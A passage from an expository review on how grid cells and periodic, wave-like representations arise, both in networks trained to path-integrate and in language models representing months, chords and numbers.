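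The theory makes some detailed predictions about rooms. In a square room, the best waves fit a whole number of times between opposite walls. If one side shrinks to two-thirds of its length, a wave that fitted three times now fits exactly twice, so grid cells with that period should keep it while others change. Dorrell and colleagues found this pattern in existing recordings, published in 2012. They also make a new prediction that experimenters can test: in circular rooms, the grids should stay triangular and have particular spacings.

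The update equation specifies little about the mechanism. It needs a different matrix for every step, which is hard to implement with fixed connections between neurons. The brain contains cells that fire in a grid pattern, but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In attractor models, these cells shift the pattern of activity as the animal moves, and estimates of the connections between real neurons match the models. No theory based on finding the best code has yet produced this arrangement.

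### Preserving distances

Ruiqi Gao and colleagues had used the same requirement earlier. In *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position* (2018), they represented a position as a vector and a movement as a matrix that acts on it. They also required a small step to change the code by the same amount in every direction, a condition on distance that *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) calls isotropic scaling. Without it, the code could change quickly as the animal walks north and hardly at all as it walks east.

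Three waves of equal frequency, with directions 120 degrees apart, meet this condition and form a triangular lattice. For a small step, the squared change in the code is approximately the sum of (k·Δx)² over the waves, which is the same in all directions. The same is true of two waves at right angles, which form a square lattice, so the condition on very small steps doesn't distinguish between the lattices. They differ over longer steps, where a term in (k·Δx)⁴ begins to matter. For three waves, this term is also the same in every direction, but for two, it is twice as large along either wave's direction as it is halfway between them. A triangular lattice therefore preserves distances over longer steps than a square one.

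Three waves require six units, a cosine and a sine for each. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, triangular patterns appeared whenever there were at least six units.

*Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), by Xu and colleagues, applied the distance condition to a nonlinear network like those in attractor models and again obtained triangular lattices, at several scales. But Dorrell and Whittington point out that in all three of these papers, the researchers divided the neurons into modules beforehand. The results are therefore better evidence for the shape of the lattice than for the existence of modules.

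### Cycles from the demand to generalise

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) arrive at repeating codes by asking what kind of memory would let a learner trained on short inputs handle long ones, rather than by starting from space. A learner that stores each symbol of a string by its position has no rule for position 41 if its training strings had at most 40 symbols. A learner that only checks whether a counter has returned to an earlier value encounters nothing new in a longer string.

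He and Wu conclude that the memory must look the same from every place, and describe its parts as clocks. A clock has finitely many states, every move can be undone, the order of moves doesn't matter, and repeating one basic move eventually reaches every state. These properties make it a cycle. Like a residue code, a clock can combine several small cycles whose periods share no common factor. Their standard periods are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which give each clock 2,310 states.

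In the main experiment, a trained network controlled three such clocks. It could move them and look up what it had recorded when a clock last showed a given value, but it never received the value itself. He and Wu trained the network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. It solved nine of fifteen tasks, including reversing a string and adding binary numbers. The transformers and LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) they trained for comparison both failed on five of those nine.

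They then replaced the clocks with longer ones, without retraining the network. With periods of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, the network reversed a string of a million symbols without error, even when trained on strings of at most five. With shorter clocks, it failed as the theory predicts. For example, clocks with 60 states should give 56% accuracy on reversing 500 random bits, because the first 60 answers are right and the rest are guesses. On average, measured accuracy was within 0.27 percentage points of the predicted curve.

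He and Wu built the cycles into the memory, so their experiment shows that a learned rule can use cycles well, but not that training would discover them. Other kinds of memory can also generalise, since networks with a stack or a tape succeeded on these five tasks in an earlier benchmark. A tape also looks the same from every position, and it has to form a loop only because physical memory is finite. The reason to choose periods without common factors is then economy, as in the residue code.

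He and Wu suggest that the brain's cycles are also in place before learning. The activity of a grid module lies on a torus because it repeats in two directions. In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) found this structure in ten-day-old rat pups, before they open their eyes or explore, so practice at navigating can't have created it. Evolution could have favoured it for path integration, but the finding fits a purely developmental explanation equally well.

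### Along a track

On straight tracks, grid cells have unevenly spaced firing fields of different heights. Yoon, Lewallen and colleagues (2016) showed in *Grid Cell Responses in 1D Environments* that these patterns fit a straight slice through a triangular lattice. If the brain optimised its code separately for each space, we would expect evenly spaced fields on a straight track.

This test is demanding because a slice can contain only certain frequencies. Each of the lattice's three plane waves becomes a wave along the track, with a frequency that depends on the angle between the plane wave and the track. For a track at 20 degrees to one plane wave, the three frequencies are 0.940, 0.766 and 0.174 times the plane waves' original frequency. The largest is always the sum of the other two. Random arrangements of the same fields usually have more than three strong frequencies. Cells from one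 module also fitted parallel slices, and the offsets between those slices predicted the offsets between the cells' grids on an open floor.

The evidence from circular tracks was less clear at first. In 2019, *Path integration maintains spatial periodicity of grid cell firing* reported evenly spaced fields with mostly one dominant frequency, and concluded that the fields were unlikely to be a slice of the grid seen in the open arena. Yim, Walton and Hedrick (2023) reanalysed the data in *Grid Cell Firing Patterns Maintain their Hexagonal Firing Patterns* and argued that the three frequencies are a property of straight slices and needn't appear on a circle. In their simulations, a single cell's activity on a circular track wasn't enough to reveal its lattice, even when the lattice was perfect. When they pooled cells from the same module, a triangular lattice appeared. This result favours the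 slice account, though the sample was small (33 cells from two rats).

The update equation allows this, since a code that works for every step on a floor also works for steps along a line. But the animals seem to use one two-dimensional code everywhere, which suggests that the symmetry of the circuit matters more than that of the particular task.

### In three dimensions

The same theory predicts a regular lattice in three dimensions, as the packing argument of Wei and colleagues did. Grieves, Jedidi-Ayoub and colleagues tested this in *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* (2021), using seven rats in a climbing frame about a metre on each side. They concentrated on 47 cells that had stable grids on a flat floor both before and after the climb. In the frame, the cells' fields were larger, further apart and no more regularly arranged than chance would produce. They also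 looked for a triangular pattern on every flat slice through the firing maps and found none beyond chance.

*Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex* (Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues, 2021) reports that recordings from flying bats showed some local order but no overall lattice. Dorrell and colleagues later suggested that animals navigate suboptimally in three dimensions. That may be true, but relying on it weakens the theory, because almost any mismatch could be explained the same way.

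Other theories predict less order. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* proposes that grid cells encode paths as sequences of active cells. It predicts more variable patterns in three dimensions, partly because spheres have several equally dense packings. The best-known of these packings consist of triangular layers, but Grieves and colleagues found no such layers. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, a network trained to predict its next sensory input developed locally ordered fields in three dimensions, perhaps because its path didn't cover the volume evenly.

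*A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* (Qi and Yartsev, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings with a two-dimensional code. It reports that individual flight paths lie along flat planes, both in the laboratory and in the wild. A triangular lattice on the plane of flight described the firing of single cells well, and the activity of whole modules showed signs of a torus. If the plane changes from one flight to the next, a map that combines many flights could look irregular even though each flight used a regular grid.

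This would preserve the update requirement, but not the prediction of a three-dimensional lattice. It is also unclear whether it explains the results from rats, which climbed along the bars of a frame. A bat flying in a corkscrew would provide a sharper test, because no single plane contains its movements. A two-dimensional code would have to leave out some of them or keep changing planes.

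## Networks trained to navigate

The theory of optimal codes derives the code that best meets a set of required conditions. Training a network on path integration is a less controlled test, because training can produce any solution that works. If grid cells follow from the task alone, they should appear in most networks that learn it.

The networks in these experiments are recurrent, so at each time step the hidden units receive their own previous activity along with a new input, the velocity of a simulated animal. The network must output some description of where the animal is.

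### The first grids

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Nothing in the input or the target repeats in space. After training, some units were active at places that formed a lattice. Others were active in parallel stripes (band cells), along one wall (border cells) or in irregular patches. Experimenters have reported all of these activity patterns in the entorhinal cortex.

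The lattice depended on the shape of the arena. Square arenas gave rectangular lattices, while triangular and hexagonal arenas gave lattices closer to triangular. Real grid cells usually have triangular lattices even in square rooms. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have probably been in rooms of other shapes, and proposed testing rats raised in a single square room. Their networks also produced grids of only one scale.

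Even here, path integration led to grid-like units only when the researchers also added noise to the units, set the speed input to zero for much of the time, and penalised high activity. The first two conditions force the network to hold a position in memory despite noise, and the third is a simple form of efficient coding.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature*. Its recurrent part fed into another layer of units, which was trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells. At each training step, a technique called dropout switched off a random half of these units. The team reported triangular grids in this layer, even in a square arena, and wrote that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

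In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the units in Banino and colleagues' network formed grids. Researchers usually identify grid cells by a grid score, which measures how well a firing map matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees. The units scored no higher than maps made by spreading random numbers over a floor and blurring them, a few of which look like lattices by chance. When the simulated animal walked past the place where a wall had been, the units' activity usually stopped changing, whereas real grid cells keep firing in a pattern.

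### How a target can produce triangles

Sorscher's group got much more regular grids from a simpler network. They used ReLU units, which can't have negative activity, and a penalty on large weights, which helped the network keep track of position beyond the walls of its training arena. The network had to output the activity of simulated place cells with an unusual centre-surround response, meaning that each cell was most active at the centre of its field and fell below its baseline in a ring around it.

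Their explanation, which Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, first set out in 2019, concerns this target. Let the columns of a matrix P be the firing maps of the place cells, and let g be the firing map of one hidden unit. The best g minimises

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1,

where σ(g) is a penalty on negative activity. Without the penalty, the best g is the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the place cells' activity. This is the leading eigenvector of PPᵀ, a matrix that records how similar the place-cell activity is at each pair of positions. If the similarity depends only on the displacement between the two positions, PPᵀ commutes with shifts, and its eigenvectors are plane waves, as on the clock. Each wave's eigenvalue is the power that the place cells' shape has at that frequency.

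A plain Gaussian bump has the most power at frequency zero. Now subtract a wide bump from a narrow one with the same total. The totals cancel, so there is no power at frequency zero, and there is little at very high frequencies because both bumps are smooth. If the bumps have widths σ_E (narrow) and σ_I (wide), the power is highest at

k² = 2 ln(σ_I²/σ_E²) / (σ_I² − σ_E²).

For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, this gives waves with a period of about 78 centimetres. The target therefore acts as a band-pass filter, which passes one range of frequencies and suppresses the rest. The filter is the same in all directions, so the frequencies it passes form a ring.

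Any mixture of waves from this ring reproduces the target about equally well, so the penalty on negative activity determines which mixture is best. The sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. The sum of three waves 120 degrees apart ranges from −1.5 to 3, so its troughs are shallow compared with its peaks. Sorscher and colleagues prove that the penalty favours sets of three waves whose frequencies, drawn as arrows, add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the waves form a triangular lattice.

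They tested the theory on three designs: a feedforward network, a version of Banino and colleagues' model, and their own recurrent network. In all three, wide bumps without a surround gave square lattices, and bumps with a surround gave irregular patterns. Combining the surround with the non-negativity constraint gave triangular lattices. The feedforward network received no velocity input and didn't path-integrate, so path integration isn't needed for triangular lattices. It does seem to be needed for a proper module, because Dorrell and Whittington note that the lattices share one orientation only when a recurrent network must also path-integrate.

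### Eleven thousand networks

In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often grids appear. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the recurrent design, the non-linear step, the optimiser and the target. A network passed as a path integrator if its error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had possible grid cells, and the target made most of the difference:

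| What the network had to output | Grid cells? |
|---|---|
| **x and y coordinates** | No |
| **Polar coordinates** | No |
| **Gaussian place cells** | No |
| **Difference of Gaussians, equal heights** | No |
| **Difference of Gaussians, tuned heights** | Rarely |
| **Difference of softmaxes** | Yes, at suitable widths |

Earlier papers had described their target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a difference of softmaxes. A softmax rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. In the theory, the choice matters because softmaxes give the two bumps the same total, so they cancel at frequency zero. If the bumps have equal heights, one twice as wide as the other has four times the total on a floor, and the strongest component of the difference is then a constant, which has no period.

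The researchers also tuned the heights to the range where the theory allows lattices. Of the 1,086 networks trained in that range, only one had better grid scores than the networks trained on softmaxes. Two networks with the same settings as that one, but different random starting points, scored poorly.

The period of the grids depended on the width of the target, as the formula implies, since doubling both widths doubles the period. Almost every network had a single module. The researcher therefore sets the period in these models, and the models do not predict the ratios between modules.

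The firing fields of real place cells vary in size, and many cells have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid cells.

The share of the 11,000 networks that developed grids depends on which settings the researchers included, so the large count is less informative than it looks. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised the share. But the main settings they list don't include the activity penalty and added noise that Cueva and Wei needed, so these results don't directly test that earlier model. The comparison between targets is stronger evidence, because grids appeared with some targets and not others while the task stayed the same.

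### The reply and the counter-replies

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply in November 2022. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) summarizes and disputes its main points. According to that summary, Sorscher and colleagues argued that the theory already accounted for the failures, that Gaussian targets can produce lattices with the right settings, and that the softmax results don't require a precisely tuned target width.

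The first point has some force. The theory specifies which targets lack the right frequencies, so a failure with one of those targets supports the theory. The brief summary on the first page of the 2023 paper also says that centre-surround outputs are essential. However, the paper's list of highlights mentions only path integration and non-negative firing, so a reader could easily conclude that these were enough. The theory also doesn't explain why most networks failed with targets that it allows.

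Schaeffer and colleagues examined the Gaussian-target code released with the reply. It used a more complex network with 50% dropout and produced square lattices. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared, but path integration was as good as before. They also noted that the reply covered only target widths of 11 to 13 centimetres. Across widths of 8 to 20 centimetres, grids often disappeared, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

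Replacing tanh units with ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, raised the scores for triangular lattices, as expected, but raised the scores for square lattices more. The same networks contained both kinds of lattice. These results conflict with the theory's prediction that non-negativity should favour triangular lattices.

Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings is a fatal problem, because the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the choice of target more serious. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, checked that target against recordings of place cells from 320 sessions. The theory requires the similarity between two positions to depend only on their displacement. In the recordings, it depended on the positions themselves, and the leading patterns weren't periodic.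 Voltage recordings from inside place cells didn't show a surround either.

Sorscher and colleagues had also suggested that the target might represent the grid cells' total input to the place cells, rather than the place cells' firing. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no technique that could measure this input. The theory could therefore still be right about the brain, but nobody can currently test this version of it.

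The two sides disagree more about what the networks are evidence for than about the mathematics. If a network develops 78-centimetre waves after training on a target that favours them, that supports the theory that the target shapes what a network learns. It is much weaker evidence about why animals have grid cells, because the researchers chose the target after seeing real grid cells. If the task alone were enough to produce grids, they should also have appeared in networks that output plain coordinates.

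### Objectives in place of targets

Other researchers have replaced the centre-surround target with general requirements on the code. Xu and colleagues required the code to change by the same amount for a small step in any direction. When they removed this requirement, they found no lattices with Gaussian targets. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds the same requirement into the network by rescaling its velocity input, and reports that triangular patterns depend on this requirement in several kinds of recurrent network.

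Dorrell and Whittington analysed a version of this condition in which the code must preserve distances within a limited range. Intermediate frequencies do best, as in the theory of optimal codes, so the condition also acts as a band-pass filter. It is easier to justify than a surround, which place cells don't seem to have.

The most complete result came from the critics themselves. In a separate 2023 paper on self-supervised learning, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks that developed several modules without any place cells or coordinates as targets. According to Dorrell and Whittington, each movement had its own weight matrix, activity couldn't be negative, and the list of activities had a fixed length. Besides path integration, training rewarded the network for

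- giving different positions clearly different codes,
- preserving short distances, and
- keeping activity low, which limits how much the network can store.

Earlier theory had already connected these ingredients to the main features of grid cells. The separate matrices lead to waves, the distance condition favours a band of frequencies, and the reward for separating positions, which has the same form as in the work of Dorrell and colleagues, favours several modules. The objectives therefore built in much of the result, although they did not specify a lattice or a number of modules, and they were requirements that an animal might plausibly have.

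The result is more impressive because Schaeffer and colleagues had already listed, in their 2022 paper, the properties they expected to be sufficient for grid cells: non-negative activity, path integration, a very large capacity, error correction, and information spread evenly across cells. Results from the 2023 networks roughly confirmed this, so it was closer to a real prediction than most results about grid cells. But the prediction was about networks. The modules in animals were already well known, and they may instead come from local interactions during development.

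### Do the networks use their grid cells?

Researchers have also compared trained networks with recordings by using the firing maps of a network's units to predict those of real neurons. Sorscher and colleagues did this for 778 entorhinal neurons from rats, and their network predicted the maps almost as well as neurons from another rat did. But so did random maps with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity spread over more dimensions tended to score higher in a similar test on mice. They cautioned that this was preliminary, but a high score may mostly reflect how many different patterns are available for the fit.

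Sorscher and colleagues tested what the units do more directly, by removing some of them. Path integration became much worse when they removed the units with the highest grid scores, but changed little when they removed those with the lowest. They also found that the network's activity lay on a torus, as it does in real grid modules, and that its connections, averaged over many units, resembled those of attractor models. They concluded that grid cells form the core of the path integrator.

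Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, came to the opposite conclusion using the same kind of network. They trained it on three environments, each with the simulated place cells in different positions. Of its 4,096 units, 604 together formed a torus that persisted across all three environments, and most of these looked like band cells. Only 56 of these 604 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

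Removing the units with high grid scores did about as much harm as removing random units, but removing 200 of the band-like units broke up the torus and left the network almost unable to path-integrate.

The two removal experiments may be compatible. A random selection includes some of the band-like units, so it is a stricter comparison than the units with the lowest grid scores. The networks also learned different numbers of environments. Still, the second experiment shows that a torus isn't evidence that a network relies on grid cells. The stripes of a set of band cells repeat in one direction, so the set marks a position on a circle. Two sets with different directions give two circles, which together also make a torus.

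In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) traced the flow of information by cutting connections between groups of units. Velocity signals went to the band cells first. Band and grid cells then updated the position together, and the grid cells passed it to the output. This gives grid cells a larger role than Schøyen and colleagues found, but band cells are essential in both accounts.

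Dorrell and Whittington describe this as splitting one two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. If a set of band cells has stripes 40 centimetres apart, a 10-centimetre step straight across the stripes shifts the cells' phase by a quarter turn. A step of the same length at 60 degrees to that direction shifts it by an eighth of a turn, and a step along the stripes doesn't shift it at all. Two sets with different directions are enough to track any movement. A triangular lattice needs a third wave, but the third wave's phase follows from the other two because the three frequencies add to zero. The network can therefore build grids from the bands afterwards, and the band-pass target rewards this.

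This supports the symmetry argument, at least for the choice of basis. Plane waves are the functions that the symmetry of movement selects, and band cells are closer to single plane waves than grid cells are. Each wave can also be updated without the others. Symmetry explains why a network might track position with bands, but not why it would combine them into triangular patterns.

*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* presents a network that path-integrates without developing any grid cells. The paper concludes that other spatial cells can also support path integration, but does not take this as evidence that the brain's grid cells play no part in it.

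Unlike these networks, the brain seems to update position using direction-sensitive grid cells that shift the grid pattern itself. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no network trained on path integration has yet shown this mechanism. A trained network can therefore match the brain's triangular firing maps, and even its torus, while updating position differently.

It is still possible that animals use bands too. Cueva and Wei cite recordings from 2012 in which a substantial share of entorhinal cells fired in band-like patterns, though the bands were less clear than in their model. Chu and colleagues have built a circuit model in which band cells send input to grid cells. If the brain works this way, silencing its band cells should disrupt path integration even when the grid cells are intact.

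## Language models: the symmetry of the task or of the data?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a short string of digits. This task has no combination table, so it isn't obvious which group, if any, should shape what the model learns. But some words name things that have a symmetry, such as the months of the year, and text about those things may have the same symmetry. In that case a theorist could derive the waves from word counts alone.

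### Circles from word counts

Joshua Engels and colleagues had already found that language models arrange the months and the days of the week in circles. To explain this, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often pairs of words appear near each other in Wikipedia. They measured the association between words i and j as

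M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other.

The association M between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February, for example, are about as strongly associated as November and December. Each row of the 12 × 12 table of associations is therefore the row above it shifted by one month. Such a table commutes with cyclic shifts, so its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves over the 12-month cycle.

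This matters because of how simple word-embedding models such as word2vec work. They give each word a list of values, and those lists approximate the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each month therefore gets a cosine and a sine at each frequency. If the association fades exponentially with the interval, and there are many equally spaced words, the wave with n cycles per year has the strength

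aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ is the distance over which the association fades, in half-years. The slowest wave is the strongest, so the two main directions of the embedding show a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in other directions.

In clock addition with one-hot inputs, symmetry could predict that the network would learn waves, but chance determined which frequencies it learned. In language models, the word counts also determine how strong each frequency should be, so the theory can predict which frequencies the model learns as well as its use of waves.

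Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them instead of a circle. It also predicts that plotting any two of the main directions against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by two oscillations of different frequencies. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in word embeddings of the years. This is better evidence for the theory than the circle of months, which researchers had seen before anyone derived it.

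They then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the counts. The months still formed a circle in the right order in the embeddings, which had 1,000 values for each of 25,000 words. Other words also follow the seasons ("ski" appears with December more than with August). A handful of these seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. The circle is therefore hard to destroy, because it comes from the calendar's effect on the whole vocabulary.

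The proofs cover word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also matched the internal activity of large language models. These models also use context, which the theory leaves out. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the argument could extend to grid cells, since a system that learns to predict an animal's next position from its past paths would also develop waves. They didn't test this, and waves alone don't produce the triangular lattice seen in grid cells.

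### Chords and stars

In October 2026, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane) made the theory much more general. It proved that if a group can act on a family of words without changing their co-occurrence statistics, the words' embeddings consist of entries of the group's irreps. The group can be non-commutative, or continuous like the rotations of a sphere.

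They first reproduced the result for the months of the year, using 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in how strongly they were associated. The average cosine between the months' predicted positions and their embeddings was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

Their non-commutative example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every note up by the same number of semitones, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones. Together these operations form a group of 24 elements. A table that has exactly this symmetry has 19 free values instead of 300, yet it explained 82% of the variation in which chords appear close together. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that figure.

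The main plane of the embedding contains two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, at frequency 5. Moving up one semitone therefore takes a chord 5/12 of a full turn around its circle. A fifth is seven semitones, so it takes the chord 35/12 of a turn, which is three full turns less one twelfth. This makes chords a fifth apart neighbours, an arrangement musicians know as the circle of fifths. Of the group's five two-dimensional irreps, this one is strongest because of how Bach wrote, not because the symmetry favours it.

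Storan and colleagues computed embeddings directly from chord counts, and the predicted circles matched them with a cosine of 0.98. Nearly symmetric counts guarantee such a close match, so the real finding is that the counts are nearly symmetric. The same circles appeared in a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91.

The third example is closest to a forecast. Other researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. The theory predicts this sphere and also further components, called spherical harmonics, which correspond to faster waves on a circle. Storan and colleagues found these further components in the expected order in five of the seven models whose activity was available.

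The evidence that this structure comes from text is weaker. In general Wikipedia text, the researchers found no relation between how often two stars are mentioned together and the angle between them in the sky. They then tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which this correlation was significant. Embeddings from those four books matched the sphere with a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. But choosing the books by that correlation made a match more likely. The researchers also acknowledge that most families of words probably have no such symmetry.

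### Waves, a helix or a bag of rules

Numbers are a harder case because a model has to calculate with them as well as represent them. Researchers keep finding periods of 2, 5 and 10 in these representations, although numbers don't wrap round and, by analogy with the years, we might expect an open curve with no special periods.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that the models use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and fast waves to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. The slow waves are mostly in the layers of hidden neurons, and the fast waves are mostly in the attention layers.

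*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies three mid-sized models and describes their representations of numbers as points on a helix. A number a has one coordinate that grows with its size, plus a cosine and a sine that trace a circle for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper proposes that the models add by rotating around these circles, as in the Clock method of small networks. A post of the same title reports that removing the helix harmed addition about as much as removing all the activity at the same place in the model. But the helix worked less well than a standard statistical summary of the activity for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so it doesn't capture everything the models store about a number.

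Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They examined four models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as two odd inputs. Each has a small effect, and together they give the right answer, 158, the highest score.

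About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one simple rule, with a match defined as an overlap above 60%. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that removing such neurons ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact.

Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features but consider them part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that is active for even answers follows a simple rule, and its activity is also a wave of period 2. Rules can also combine as remainders do. For example, if an answer ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180, it must be 158, 168 or 178. The accounts differ on whether the neurons form an organised system, which can't be determined just by listing the rules that individual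 neurons match.

### Spikes without structure

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed the Fourier transform of the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and classical word embeddings.

They found the same spikes without using a model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which is enough to produce a period of 10.

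A spike is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about remainders. As a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that can use only weighted sums of the embedding's values, to find each number's remainder for a period T. They scored it with

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect result. The three networks in this comparison had about 300 million parameters or slightly fewer, and trained on the same 10 billion tokens:

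| | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10? | κ for odd or even | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| **Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent design)** | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| **LSTM (an older recurrent design)** | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| **Raw frequencies, no model** | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A κ of 85% for the last digit means that the probe got about 87% of the digits right.

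Embeddings can have a spike at period 10 even when a probe cannot read the remainders from them. Sorting the 1,000 numbers by last digit gives ten classes, and the total power at period 10 and its harmonics is exactly 1,000 times the variance between the classes' average embeddings. A spike therefore shows that the averages differ. But if the embeddings within each class are scattered much more widely than the averages, the classes overlap and the probe fails. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its classes were about a hundred times less separable relative to the scatter within them.

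Fu and colleagues warn that earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, inferred too much from Fourier spectra. The warning is fair when spectra are the only evidence, but it applies less to Nanda and colleagues, who also deleted the frequencies and found that the loss rose. That wouldn't happen if the frequencies were a by-product of the data.

### What makes remainders readable

To find out which part of the data matters, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer with different kinds of information removed:

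| What the model trained on | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| **Normal text** | 85.4% |
| **At most eight numbers visible together** | 77.2% |
| **Only 64 tokens of context** | 72.0% |
| **Never two numbers visible together** | 45.0% |
| **Only two tokens of context** | 40.6% |
| **Numbers exchanged for those of other documents** | 28.8% |
| **Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies kept** | Chance |

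The spikes remained after every change. Remainders are readable only with information about which words and other numbers a number appears with, and no single source accounts for all of the score. This explanation resembles the one for the months, although nobody has yet derived the remainders from a symmetry of the counts.

The data aren't enough either, since the LSTM was trained on the same text and its κ was at chance. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised its κ to 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also mattered. The transformer reached 85.4% for the last digit with an optimiser called Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW.

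### Addition, one token at a time

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimisers produced clear spikes and almost perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. With numbers of up to three digits, the scores stayed near chance and the spectra varied from run to run. One of the two AdamW runs grokked, and the other never generalised.

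The difference comes from the tokens. The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, splits long numbers into groups of three digits. To compute 123,456 + 654,789, the network has to produce the tokens 778 and 245. The second comes from 456 + 789 = 1,245, which wraps round to 245 and carries 1. Each output token is therefore a sum on a 1,000-hour clock, apart from the carry. The three-digit sums never exceeded 999, so they never wrapped round. The theory of small networks gives no reason to expect waves in that case, and this experiment fits the theory.

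In a more direct comparison, two networks learned six-digit addition, one with three-digit tokens and the other with tokens of up to six digits. Only the first developed the decimal spikes and readable remainders. The sums were the same, so the symmetry of addition alone can't explain the difference, and a theorist has to count the notation as part of the task. However, tokens of up to six digits also mean up to a million symbols, each of which appears rarely in training, and this may be partly why the second network didn't develop the spikes and remainders.

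The researchers then wrote the numbers in other bases. Training in base 10 made remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 readable, and training in base 15 did the same for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 gave no readable remainders, only spikes at arbitrary frequencies.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, but 16 is not a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor. I doubt this is the whole explanation. Parity is a valid partial answer on a 16-hour clock, because the parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum. Small networks also learn waves on clocks with a prime number of hours, even though those clocks can't be split into smaller ones.

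### Six months after August

Questions about months should be the best case for the symmetry argument in a language model. The months lie on a circle, and the task is addition modulo 12, as on a clock. A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating the circle halfway.

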